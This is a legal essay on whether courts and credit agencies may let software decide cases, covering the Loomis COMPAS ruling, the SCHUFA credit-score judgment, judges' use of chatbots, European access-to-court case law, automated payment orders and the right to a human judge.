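Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, and charged him with five crimes as a repeat offender. Loomis denied taking part in the shooting and said he had only driven the car afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the other three, but under the terms the judge could still consider them. The two remaining charges carried at most 17 years and 6 months.

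Loomis's presentence report included his scores from COMPAS, a risk assessment tool made by Northpointe. COMPAS uses the defendant's criminal file and an interview to score the risk of pretrial, general and violent reoffending, each from 1 to 10. Loomis scored high on all three. The report warned that the scores are not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender goes to prison, but the prosecutor still cited them as factors in choosing the sentence.

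The trial judge, Scott Horne, told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and record under supervision, and the risk tools. According to the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis's two consecutive terms add up to eleven years, six in confinement and five under supervision.

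Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that using the score violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. A defendant has a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and Loomis said he could not check the information while Northpointe kept its formula secret. He also argued that he had a right to an individual sentence, whereas COMPAS describes groups, and that the formula should not have taken his sex into account.

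Northpointe treats COMPAS as a trade secret and does not disclose how the tool weighs its factors. The justices replied that Loomis could at least check what went in. His report listed 21 questions and their answers, including that he had 12 earlier arrests, and he had the same copy as the judge. Checking them could reveal a false answer but not a bad formula. The PSA's point tables are public, so a defendant can show how much a pending charge adds to his score and argue that it deserves less weight. Loomis could not make that kind of argument. A defence expert, David Thompson, testified that the sentencing court did not know whether the tool compared defendants with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

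Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote in a concurring opinion that the justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how COMPAS works and had received few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, but the court refused it over her dissent.

On individual sentencing, the court largely accepted Loomis's premise that risk scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, much as car insurers rate groups of drivers. A young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision can score medium or high for violence without having committed a violent offence. The state's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with the tool in about 10 percent of cases. But the justices reasoned that a judge who also knows the rest of the case is better off with the score than without it, as long as it does not determine the sentence.

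The Wisconsin Supreme Court also rejected Loomis's objection to the use of sex in the risk formula. It reasoned that men and women reoffend at different rates, so a formula that ignored the difference would misjudge both. It also found that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex. He had not brought an equal protection claim, which might have served him better, because the US Supreme Court has refused to let loose statistical generalisations about men and women justify treating them differently.

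The evidence on COMPAS's accuracy was mixed. A 2007 California study found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. A second California study, in 2010, concluded that it was reliable, though its violence scale fell short of the conventional standard. Nobody had yet validated it on a Wisconsin population. An analysis of 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, concluded that the tool wrongly rated black defendants as higher-risk far more often than white defendants. Northpointe disputed this conclusion.

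### What the Wisconsin court allowed

In July 2016 the court upheld the sentence and set limits on the use of COMPAS. Judges may consider a score, but they may not use it to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. It may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether the offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any sentencing report with a COMPAS score must list these limits and, according to the full opinion in FindLaw's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, give judges five warnings:

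- The makers have invoked trade secrecy to withhold how the tool weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores come from group data, so they identify high-risk groups and not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the tool rates a disproportionate share of minority offenders as high-risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has cross-validated it for Wisconsin, and it needs constant monitoring as populations change.
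- The tool was meant for the corrections department's decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

The limits are hard to apply. A judge may not use the score to determine whether somebody goes to prison, but may use it as one factor in assessing whether that person can be supervised safely outside prison. A defendant who can't be will usually go to prison. Horne had mentioned the score in this context, when he ruled out probation.

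Horne had also sentenced Loomis without the five warnings, which did not exist yet. The justices did not think this mattered, because he had said at a later hearing that without the score the sentence "would have been exactly the same". The score had only corroborated what he already thought. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. The ruling easily passes the reasons test, because a judge who believed Loomis had taken part in a shooting, and who knew his record under supervision, had enough grounds to refuse probation.

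The evidence about the judge's thinking is weak because it came from the judge himself, after the defendant had challenged his decision. He may well have been right, but a judge may not notice the effect of anchoring, and Loomis had to prove improper reliance by clear and convincing evidence. Critics have faulted *State v. Loomis* for this and other reasons, and the law journal comment *Algorithmic Injustice* argues that the court failed to protect due process. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack agreed with the result but wrote separately because the majority had used "consider" and "rely" interchangeably. She insisted that judges may consider a score but may not rely on it. Her distinction is sound but difficult to enforce, because a judge who mentions the score among four factors could be doing either.

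The reasons test is weakest in borderline cases. Suppose a woman is convicted of theft, and her record would justify either probation or a year in jail. The judge is leaning towards probation, sees a high score and gives her a year, citing the sum she stole and her earlier convictions. Those reasons would support the sentence even without the score, but without it the judge would have given her probation. The test can show that a sentence is lawful without the recommendation, but not that the judge would have imposed it.

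### A credit score that counts as a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with the same kind of secrecy in a dispute over a loan. A lender turned down a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. The agency disclosed her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions. When the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether Article 22 applied.

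Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court reads this as a general prohibition that applies even if the person never invokes it. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, put forward a point of view and contest the decision.

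In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21, the Court of Justice of the EU set out three conditions for the prohibition on automated decisions: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The court applied these conditions to the credit score rather than to the lender's refusal of the loan, in which a human might have been involved. It held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a probability, and the credit agency SCHUFA had calculated this one automatically. The effects condition was also met, because the Wiesbaden court had found that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. Where a lender draws strongly on the score, calculating it is therefore itself an automated decision.

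The judges wanted to close a gap in legal protection. People subject to an automated decision are entitled to meaningful information about its logic. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, OQ could not have demanded this information from SCHUFA, and the lender generally does not have it. SCHUFA could then have avoided Article 22 by leaving the last step to someone else. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case went back to Wiesbaden, where the court had to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

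SCHUFA argued that somebody else takes the decision, which is also the usual defence of court software. After this judgment, a human signature at the end does not by itself take a score outside Article 22. But the judgment does not carry over directly to courts. The judges reasoned from a situation with three parties, and the gap in legal protection that concerned them is smaller where a court runs its own program and can explain it. Criminal cases mostly fall under a separate 2016 directive, which contains a similar prohibition. Article 22 also does not guarantee anybody a human judge, because a law can authorise automated decisions if it contains suitable safeguards.

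The two courts also looked at different evidence. The Wisconsin court asked what had influenced one judge in one case, while the court in the SCHUFA case looked at a pattern across many loan applications and did not need to know how OQ's banker had reasoned. A pattern is easier to prove, and Loomis would have been better off with figures on how often Wisconsin judges refuse probation to defendants with high scores.

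Such figures can mislead, however, because a judge may agree with the tool without being influenced by it. Suppose that a judge working alone would reach the same outcome as the tool in 90 cases out of 100, and reaches it in 97 with the tool on the screen. The tool may have changed only seven outcomes, although the 97 percent agreement rate suggests that it decides nearly every case. To apply the weight test properly, a court needs to know how judges rule without the tool, and few courts collect such data. The Court of Justice did not have to address this problem, because the Wiesbaden court's question was already based on the assumption that lenders draw strongly on the score.

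### The amendment proposed in 2025

The European Commission proposed a new version of Article 22 in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

The EU's member states, which negotiate through the Council, seem to have had similar doubts. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed a Council draft that appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note of 17 April on a later draft, describes a compromise that keeps the prohibition but makes one exception easier to use. Under the compromise, an automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would affect loan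 applicants but hardly litigants, who have no contract with the court.

None of this is law yet. The Council of the EU agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, the date of its press release *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament have to wait until Parliament has its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Parliament was still discussing the package in November, the news site Netzpolitik reported in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*. Until the institutions agree, the version of Article 22 that the Court interpreted in the SCHUFA case remains in force.

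### Could the judge have ruled otherwise?

When no outside agency supplies a score, the dispute is usually about the word "solely". *Rights of the data subject*, a chapter of the UK's version of the GDPR, now defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this definition must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision.

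The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had taken a similar view in 2023. Four Uber drivers challenged the company's decision to deactivate their accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their part in the decision was little more than symbolic.

Spain's data protection authority has published criteria for telling real review from symbolic review. According to Hogan Lovells' *Spanish DPA's guidelines for humanizing automated decisions*, they cover whether the reviewer knows enough to evaluate the output and the system's limitations, is free from pressure (including automation bias), and has the information and opportunity to intervene in time. This fairly detailed freedom test overlaps with the four freedoms that make up the right to depart, but it also covers the judge's knowledge and access to the file, which a legal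 right to disagree does not provide.

Suppose a judge has four hours to review 40 draft rulings in drunk-driving cases. That leaves six minutes for each, which is enough to read the draft but not the file behind it. If one driver had a medical emergency in the car and the draft omits it, the draft's reasons may still look impeccable, and the judge has no way of finding out. The judge may depart from the draft without penalty but lacks the information that would justify doing so.

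The freedom test can also miss cases where a recommendation has in effect become the decision, because it only concerns what people could have done. A judge with a whole day for each case can still sign whatever the software proposes, and OQ's lender was presumably free to give her the loan. The table applies all three tests to the examples so far.

| Case | Did the output carry great weight? | Do the reasons stand without it? | Could the person in practice have decided otherwise? |
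|---|---|---|---|
| Loomis | No, by the judge's own account | Yes | Yes |
| The borderline theft | Yes, it tipped the balance | Yes | Yes |
| OQ's loan | Yes | Probably not | Yes, though lenders rarely did |
| Forty drafts in an afternoon | Yes | There are no others | Hardly |

Only the weight test gives the right answer in all four rows, as expected, since it comes closest to the definition. It is also the hardest to apply, because it depends on what the judge was thinking. The other two tests are more practical, because a court administration can check in advance whether its judges have the time and the files they need to disagree, and an appeal court can check afterwards whether the reasons are sound.

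### Judges who consulted a chatbot

Chatbots make the problem worse because they produce the reasons as well as the result. In January 2023 a labour judge in Cartagena, Colombia, had to decide whether a health insurer could charge fees for an autistic child's therapies. He asked ChatGPT, which answered that the child was exempt, and he included the exchange in his ruling in the child's favour.

The case reached Colombia's Constitutional Court, which found no violation of due process in judgment T-323 of 2024. It reasoned that the chatbot had not taken the judge's place, because he had used it after forming his decision and his ruling also rested on legislation and earlier case law. The court nonetheless warned that AI must not replace human reasoning, and told the body that administers the courts to issue guidelines. This is the reasons test again, together with a finding that the judge decided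 before he used the chatbot. That order matters because ChatGPT had answered the central legal question of the case, which makes its answer a recommendation. If the judge had asked first and then looked for authorities to support the answer, the published ruling could have looked the same.

The judge in Cartagena had been open about using AI. In Esquel, in the Argentine province of Chubut, a judge convicted a man of robbery in 2025 in a written ruling that still contained a chatbot's line offering a revised section, ready to copy and paste. The criminal appeal chamber annulled the conviction in October and ordered a new trial before a different judge, because it could not follow how the judge had reached his conclusions and because a judge may not delegate the reasoning in a criminal case.

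The line offered a revised version of a section, so the judge may have reached his verdict at the trial and used the chatbot only as an editor. But an appeal court has only the written reasons to go on, and if it doubts whose reasons they are, it can't apply the reasons test. The chamber decided that this uncertainty was enough. That seems right for a criminal conviction, where the state has to justify the punishment, although it gives judges an incentive to remove traces of chatbot use more carefully.

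A third case, from Quebec, came to public attention in March 2026. A ruling had cited invented cases, and the province's courts then adopted joint guidelines. An invented precedent shows that nobody looked it up, as in the American orders that Judges Wingate and Neals had to correct. It is weaker evidence about who chose the outcome, because a judge can reach a conclusion unaided and use AI only for the citations.

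### Rules that reserve tasks to the judge

Some legislatures and courts have tried to settle the matter in advance by naming the tasks a judge must perform. Their wording varies a good deal, and the differences become clear when it is applied to a judge who receives a complete draft ruling, reads it, agrees with it and signs. The table gives the Italian and French wording in translation.

| Rule | Operative words | Does it bar a draft that the judge reads and adopts? |
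|---|---|---|
| Italy, Law 132 of 2025, Article 15 | "every decision on the interpretation and application of the law" is always for the judge, as are the assessment of facts and evidence and the adoption of rulings | Not if the judge really assessed the case |
| France, data protection act of 1978, now Article 47 | no court decision that assesses a person's conduct may have as its basis automated processing meant to evaluate aspects of their personality | Only if the draft relies on such a profile |
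| Virginia, statute of 2025 on AI tools in criminal justice | no decision "without the involvement of a human decision-maker" | No |
| India, Kerala High Court's policy of July 2025 for the district courts | no use of AI to arrive at "any findings, reliefs, order or judgment" | Yes, if the draft contains the findings |

Virginia's rule covers decisions from pretrial release to parole and leaves each one to the official in charge of it. But it requires only "involvement", which is a low threshold. The judge with 40 drafts is involved in all of them, so she would meet Virginia's standard but might not meet the British one, which requires meaningful involvement. The statute also lets defendants challenge an AI recommendation as far as other law permits, which may help them more than the involvement requirement.

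The Italian list is the most complete and covers almost everything judging involves, but the word "decision" is a problem. A judge who reads a draft and agrees with its view of the evidence can say that agreeing was the decision. Whether that is true depends on what the judge did before agreeing, and Article 15 does not require any particular step, such as reading the file first. The judge with six minutes per case would be in breach of Article 15 only if someone could prove what happened in those six minutes.

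France's rule dates from 1978, when lawmakers had government databases in mind. It covers only the use of personal profiles in rulings on people's conduct, so it does not apply to a draft judgment on an unpaid invoice. Within that area it is unusually strict, because the same article forbids automated processing as the *sole* basis for other kinds of decision but omits "sole" for court rulings. A French judge who refused probation for Horne's four reasons would have to argue that the score only confirmed the ruling and was no part of its basis.

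The Kerala policy restricts what the tool may do, so applying it does not require knowing what the judge was thinking. A judge who lets a program write the findings breaks the rule, even after reading them carefully, but one who decides first and then asks for help with the wording probably does not. This is the clearest of the four rules, but it forgoes the most help, including drafts in routine cases that a careful judge would not have changed. It is also hard to enforce against a judge who uses a chatbot privately, since only a disclosure duty or a leftover line like the one in Esquel would reveal the use.

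## The right of access to a judge

Some court software issues orders that take effect unless somebody objects, so a judge sees a case only on request. By contrast, a judge who signs 40 draft rulings in an afternoon is at least given every case. Whether these automatic orders satisfy the right of access to a judge depends mainly on when the right requires a judge to be involved.

### A right the text does not mention

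Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles everyone to a fair and public hearing by "an independent and impartial tribunal established by law". It applies to criminal charges and to disputes over a person's civil rights and obligations. It does not state that a person may start a case.

Golder, a prisoner in England, wanted to sue a prison officer named Laird for libel over an accusation Laird had made against him about an incident in the prison in October 1969. In March 1970 Golder asked the Home Secretary, the minister responsible for prisons, for permission to consult a solicitor, and the minister refused. The British government argued that Article 6 governs only how a court conducts a case that has already begun.

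In *Golder v. United Kingdom* (1975), the European Court of Human Rights rejected the argument that Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights covers only pending cases. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, a state could abolish its courts, or hand whole classes of dispute to bodies that depend on the government, without breaching the article. Guarantees of a fair, public and speedy trial are worthless if there is no trial. The judges therefore read a right of access to a court into the article. They added that a court, not the Home Secretary, should assess the prospects of Golder's claim. A program that turned away hopeless claims before any judge saw them would be doing what the Home Secretary did, even if it assessed the claims more accurately.

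The right of access is not absolute, and the Court accepted that states may regulate it, for example for minors. A state may set deadlines, fees and formal conditions for reaching a tribunal, but the tribunal itself must be independent. Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights also guarantees a "competent, independent and impartial tribunal". The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, called this an absolute right without exceptions in its General Comment 32 (2007). That statement concerns the qualities of the tribunal, so it is compatible with limits on access.

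Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights covers more kinds of dispute than Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It protects any right under EU law, including in asylum and tax cases, which mostly fall outside Article 6. It also provides for legal aid to people who need it for effective access to a court. It binds member states only when they implement EU law.

### What counts as a tribunal

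A tribunal need not be called a court. A European Court of Human Rights guide to its case law lists a Greek forestry disputes committee and the Court of Arbitration for Sport among the bodies that have qualified. A tribunal must be independent and impartial, decide according to law after a set procedure, and have the power to make decisions that bind the parties. The power to give advice is not enough, even if the authorities follow the advice in the great majority of cases.

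A program that only makes recommendations cannot be the tribunal, however often the judge agrees with it. Someone else must have the power to decide and must use it. In *Chevrol v. France* (2003), France's highest administrative court had to settle whether a treaty applied, and it adopted a minister's opinion, as its own case law required. The claimant had no chance to contest that opinion. The European Court of Human Rights held that the French court had not exercised full jurisdiction, which is the power to examine every relevant question of fact and law. A judge who treated a risk score as settled and refused to hear argument about it would be in a similar position, although the French case was worse because the minister was part of the government.

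"Established by law" also covers who sits on the bench, as the European Court of Human Rights' *Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v. Iceland* (2020) shows. When Iceland was setting up a new court of appeal, an expert committee sent the justice minister a list of the best-qualified candidates, and the minister then made a proposal to parliament (Bustos, 2021, *Comment to the Judgement ECHR Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v Iceland*). The minister had replaced four of the committee's choices, and one of the replacements later sat on Ástráðsson's criminal appeal. The Court found a violation under a three-step test. There must be a manifest breach of national law, the breach must concern a fundamental rule of the appointment procedure, and the national courts must have failed to review and redress it effectively.

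The judges added that a tribunal consists of people chosen on merit, for their technical competence and moral integrity. This is good support for the view that a state would have to use a lawful procedure, open to review by a court, to choose any program that decides cases. If one badly appointed judge makes a court unlawful, a badly chosen program that takes part in every case should be a greater concern. The judges' statement is weaker support for the view that software can never be a tribunal, because they were describing how to appoint people and had not been asked about machines. Härmand (2023), a judge in Estonia, noted in *AI Systems' Impact on the Recognition of Foreign Judgements* that the Court had not yet dealt with AI in the courts.

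### Rights that resemble it

Several other rights resemble the right of access to a judge but give less protection, or a different kind. Suppose a program orders a woman to pay a 900-euro phone bill that she thinks she has already paid.

| Right | What she can demand | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a judge | A binding decision on whether she owes the money | A tribunal |
| Access to justice | Also clear information, affordable help and a result she can enforce | The state as a whole |
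| Appeal | A second ruling, where the law provides for one | A higher court |
| Explanation | The reasons for the order and the software's part in it | Whoever issued the order |
| Human intervention under Article 22 of the GDPR | A person who reconsiders an automated decision | Possibly an employee of the organisation that made it |

Access to justice is the broadest of these. In *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (2025), Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, cites a 2019 survey in which 49 percent of respondents had had a legal problem in the previous two years, and fewer than a third of them had sought advice. Even a country whose courts are open to everyone can leave most people with legal problems without help.

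A right of appeal arises only after a tribunal has ruled. Article 6 does not oblige states to set up courts of appeal, but any they set up must respect its guarantees. Article 14 of the Covenant, however, gives anyone convicted of a crime the right to have a higher tribunal review the case.

An explanation may help the woman see that the phone company overlooked her payment, but it does not cancel the order. A human who reconsiders the order does not have to be independent either. *Golder* makes a similar distinction within the Convention, since Article 13 guarantees a remedy before a "national authority", which need not be a tribunal.

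### A judge first, or a judge on request?

In 1968 and 1975 Germany moved minor offences out of its criminal law. Administrative authorities now fined the offenders, and a court became involved only if somebody objected. The authorities in Heilbronn fined a man named Öztürk for a traffic offence. The district court heard his objection through an interpreter and then charged him 63.90 marks for the interpreter.

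Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a free interpreter to anyone facing a criminal charge who needs one. In *Öztürk v. Germany* (1984), the European Court of Human Rights had to decide whether this covered a traffic offence that Germany had reclassified as non-criminal. The Court held by thirteen votes to five that the charge was criminal under Article 6, because the rule applied to all road users and the fine served to punish and deter. A state cannot avoid Article 6 by renaming an offence, so Öztürk should not have had to pay for his interpreter.

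The Court observed, almost in passing, that minor offences are so numerous that a state may have good reason to let administrative authorities punish them, provided that the person can take the decision to a tribunal that offers the guarantees of Article 6. A judge therefore need not be involved until after the authority has decided. This matters for automation because the reasoning does not depend on a human official having issued the fine, though the Court was not considering any other possibility.

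The practical argument for this arrangement is strong. The German government put the number of minor offences at about five million a year. If judges spent only four minutes on each, they would need 333,000 hours a year, the full working time of nearly 200 judges, and would mostly be confirming fines that the drivers were willing to pay.

The Court has since applied Article 6 to penalty points, fines for breaches of the peace and similar matters, according to legalblog.ie. States have lost cases where no court could review the penalty or the court's powers were too limited. In *Lauko v. Slovakia* (1998), a man fined for a petty offence could not challenge the fine in court. In *Schmautzer v. Austria* (1995), a driver fined for not wearing a seat belt could go to court, but the court lacked full power to overturn the decision on questions of fact and law.

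The later hearing is an adequate substitute only if the court has full jurisdiction. According to the Court's guide, the reviewing court must be able to re-examine the facts central to the case, answer the decisive arguments, and either replace the decision or send it back. It must also be able to consider whether any penalty is too harsh. A court that has these powers but declines to use them also breaches Article 6.

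The Court does relax these requirements in some fields. In *Fazia Ali v. United Kingdom* (2015), on housing for homeless families, it accepted a limited review because officials had already inquired thoroughly into the facts. The review required depends on the subject, the safeguards in the first procedure and what the person disputes. Automated fines and payment orders usually depend on simple facts, such as who was driving or whether somebody paid, and the Court expects closer review of such facts than in technical fields such as town planning. A program that has never heard the person also offers few safeguards that would justify a lighter review. The judge should therefore examine the whole case afresh.

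*De Cubber v. Belgium* (1984) also limits *Öztürk*. One of the trial judges had earlier investigated the accused, and Belgium argued that a fair appeal could repair this. The Court refused to extend its reasoning on administrative bodies to an ordinary criminal court, which must itself satisfy Article 6 from the start. A program could therefore perhaps issue a parking fine if a judge is available afterwards, but not a prison sentence.

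### Orders for payment

The same arrangement exists for debts. Regulation 1896/2006 created the European order for payment, a fast procedure for cross-border money claims that the debtor is not expected to contest. The creditor fills in a standard form and describes the evidence. The court checks whether the form meets the requirements and whether the claim appears to be founded. Article 8 allows the court to automate this examination, and the preamble says that a judge need not carry it out.

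A European order for payment must state that it rests only on the creditor's information, which the court has not verified. The debtor has 30 days to object and need not give reasons. An objection moves the dispute to ordinary civil proceedings unless the creditor prefers to drop it. If the debtor does nothing, the order becomes enforceable across the EU, apart from Denmark, and a court can reopen it only in exceptional circumstances.

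This design is fair to a debtor who receives the order, understands it and disagrees, because an objection cancels the order even if the debtor gives no reasons. A debtor who does not object, perhaps because they never received or understood the order, can be bound by it even though the creditor has not proved the claim. The Court of Justice of the EU limited this for consumers in *Bondora* (2019), holding that a court may ask the creditor for the contract terms and check them for unfairness even if the consumer has not objected. A program that only checks whether the form is complete would not carry out this review.

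### The robot judge that Estonia did not build

Estonia is often said to have a robot judge. The story comes from a March 2019 *Wired* article about a supposed project to have AI decide small claims. The Estonian Ministry of Justice's *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) calls the article misleading and denies that there was ever such a project, or even an ambition to start one.

Estonia has a payment order procedure in a single department of one courthouse. Software tracks deadlines and generates and sends the documents, while court officials run the proceedings and check some details by hand, such as the debtor's address. The ministry described it as a simple procedure with few steps that could become fully automatic. Härmand calls it semi-automatic and dates it to 2006, long before the current interest in AI. Estonian law now allows a judge, an assistant judge or the system itself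 to issue a payment order.

Estonia's automated payment orders affect far more people than a pilot of a robot judge would. According to the law firm NJORD Law, Estonian county courts received 45,566 payment order applications in 2020, compared with 33,658 other civil matters. Härmand writes that an automatically generated order is a final decision, which creditors can enforce like any other. The system does not weigh the evidence, and no person does so unless the debtor objects.

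Estonia's expedited payment order procedure covers debts of up to 8,000 euros, and payday lenders used it heavily. ERR News' *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases* reports that judges concluded, after long deliberation, that the procedure does not suit consumer credit, because many lenders had not followed the rules on responsible lending. Baltic News' *Payday lenders do not fear collapse after courts stop processing payment orders* explains that the procedure gives courts no way to assess the merits of a claim. Debtors already had the right to object, but the judges evidently did not think that this identified the loans that broke those rules.

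### A thousand judgments in Los Angeles

How well a right to request a judge protects people depends on how many of them use it. The most useful figures come from Los Angeles, where humans, not software, handle the claims. If a defendant there does not answer a lawsuit, the court can issue a default judgment, which is a ruling for the claimant without a contest. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that defendants respond in only 6 percent of debt collection cases at the Los Angeles Superior Court.

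They also audited 188 cases from 2023 and 2024 in which the court had given default judgment to a company that buys old debts. Three trained law students independently checked each file against the legal requirements, and the majority view counted. Four percent of the cases had a defect that should have ruled out judgment altogether, such as a debt too old to sue over or no proof that the company owned it. In 10 percent, the court should have awarded less, and 32 percent contained errors that the claimant should have had to correct before judgment.

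Suppose a program issued 1,000 such judgments and a judge looked only at those that somebody objected to. At the Los Angeles response rate, 60 people would reach a judge and 940 would not. If 4 percent of the 940 judgments had a decisive defect, about 38 people would have to pay under a judgment that no court should have given. Roughly 94 others would have to pay too much.

The 38 is only an illustration. Four percent of 188 is about eight cases, so chance alone would allow a true rate from 2 to 8 percent, or about 20 to 75 people in the example. More importantly, court staff had already reviewed all the audited cases, so the 4 percent measures errors that human reviewers missed, not errors made by a program. A program would probably do worse if it checked only the form, but it might do better if it read all 55 pages of an average file.

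The audit is therefore awkward for people who want a human to decide first, because in Los Angeles a human already does. The problem is that the court's research attorneys have only about four minutes per case to verify more than a dozen requirements, for as many as 30,000 requests a year. That comes to 2,000 hours, or roughly one full-time job. The students took 14 minutes on average, and at that pace the work would take about 7,000 hours. On these figures, the largest trial court in the United States could give every file one careful reading by hiring about three more lawyers.

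More objections would prevent only some of the wrong judgments. If 300 of the 1,000 people responded instead of 60, and their cases had defects as often as the others, 28 of the 38 wrong judgments would remain. The number would fall further if people with a good defence were much more likely to respond, but a person who has never heard of the company suing them may well take its letter for a scam. Checking the uncontested cases before judgment would cover all 38. Somebody, or reliable software whose warnings a person follows up, would have to look for a missed deadline or a missing document even if the defendant says nothing. This does not require a hearing in every case, which would waste everyone's time where the debt is plainly owed.

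Debt buyers can use AI to file more claims, as Worledge and colleagues point out, so the pressure to skip this check may grow. If courts respond by automating judgments, creditors will use software to file claims, courts will use software to decide them, and debtors will only receive a letter.

### What stands between a person and the judge

A right to a judge on request is of little use to someone who never learns of the order. An order sent to an old address becomes final as easily as any other, so Estonia's manual check of addresses protects debtors more than its description suggests. Härmand interprets EU case law as making proper service of a claim part of the right to a defence. Other member states may also refuse to recognise a default judgment if the defendant did not receive the claim in time to answer it.

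A short deadline can keep people from reaching a judge even when they have received notice. In a case involving the Austrian haulage company LKW Walter (2022), a Slovenian order written in Slovenian gave the company eight days to object, with reasons. EU law at the time also gave recipients a week, since extended to two, to refuse a document in a language they did not understand. The Court of Justice held, relying on Article 47 of the Charter, that the two periods may not start at the same time, because the company would then effectively lose one of them. The European order for payment gives debtors more time, 30 days, and it helps even more that they can object by ticking a box without giving reasons, since someone who can't afford a lawyer may not be able to write a defence.

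Fees can have the same effect as refusing access to a judge. In *Kreuz v. Poland* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights found a breach of Article 6 because a court had asked a man for a fee about as high as the average annual salary. Smaller sums matter when the dispute is small. Öztürk would have had to pay 63.90 marks for an interpreter when he used his right to go before a judge, and the lawfulness of the German system depended on that right.

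Fear of a worse result can also deter people from going to court. A German driver who objects to a fine may receive a higher one from the court, and the notice must include a warning about this. The rule discourages frivolous objections, but it may also lead a driver who is 70 percent sure of being right to pay the fine. This may be acceptable where a human official has at least looked at the case. It is much harder to defend if a program issued the fine, because the objection is then the driver's first chance to have a person consider the case. A court that automates the first decision should at least make objecting free and rule out a worse outcome.

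### What the UN report and CEPEJ add

Satterthwaite's report to the UN General Assembly interprets the guarantee of an independent and impartial tribunal as including a right to a human judge, and recommends that states uphold this right. The judges she consulted agreed that AI must never replace a human in making final decisions. She also warns against treating small claims as an exception, because people may depend heavily on the money, and writes that they "should not be required to forfeit the right to human adjudication". She reports that some states already use or are considering automated decisions under a judge's supervision for high-volume cases such as air passengers' complaints.

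This is an expert's reading of the Covenant. It binds no state, and the report cites no judgment that establishes it. Satterthwaite's wording also leaves open whether a judge must decide first or merely be available afterwards. A debtor who can object within 30 days has access to a human judge, and nobody has required her to give anything up. But if 94 percent of people never use that access, most cases end without a human judge deciding them, which is what Satterthwaite wants to prevent. Her warning about small claims points towards requiring a judge to decide first.

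Paragraph 62 of CEPEJ's guidelines treats automated systems that replace or hinder access to human decisions as a threat to the right of access to a court. Under paragraph 63, safeguards should guarantee "meaningful access to a human judge", confine generative AI to an assisting role and prohibit the total automation of judicial decisions. An order that a program issues alone is totally automated when it takes effect, even if someone can object later. Paragraph 70 also calls for mandatory human review of AI-assisted decisions, and does not make that review depend on a complaint.

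CEPEJ names payment orders, standardised administrative fines and small claims as suitable areas for AI pilot projects, provided that all the evidence is in documents and a human still makes every legal decision. But its guidelines cover only generative AI. A court could keep using a form-based system like Estonia's, which issues orders without reading anything, but a human would have to approve each order from a language model that read the whole file and found the missing contract. The distinction makes some sense, because a fixed form fails in predictable ways and a language model may invent a document. However, the guidelines would not protect the 38 people in the example if an older program issued the judgments.

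## Must the judge be human?

No major human rights treaty expressly requires a judge to be human, though people generally assume that a debtor who objects to an automatic payment order will go before a human judge. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights guarantee a tribunal, but neither defines one as a group of people. Lawyers disagree about whether the treaties imply that judges must be human.

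### What the drafters took for granted

Farooqui argues in *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka* ("The right to be judged by a human", 2026) that both treaties do imply a right to be judged by a human. The right he describes is fairly modest, since it allows AI to assist as long as a human judicial officer makes or supervises the final decision. On his account, the drafters of the Convention assumed a human judge and had no reason to specify one, because non-human judges were still science fiction when states adopted it in 1950.

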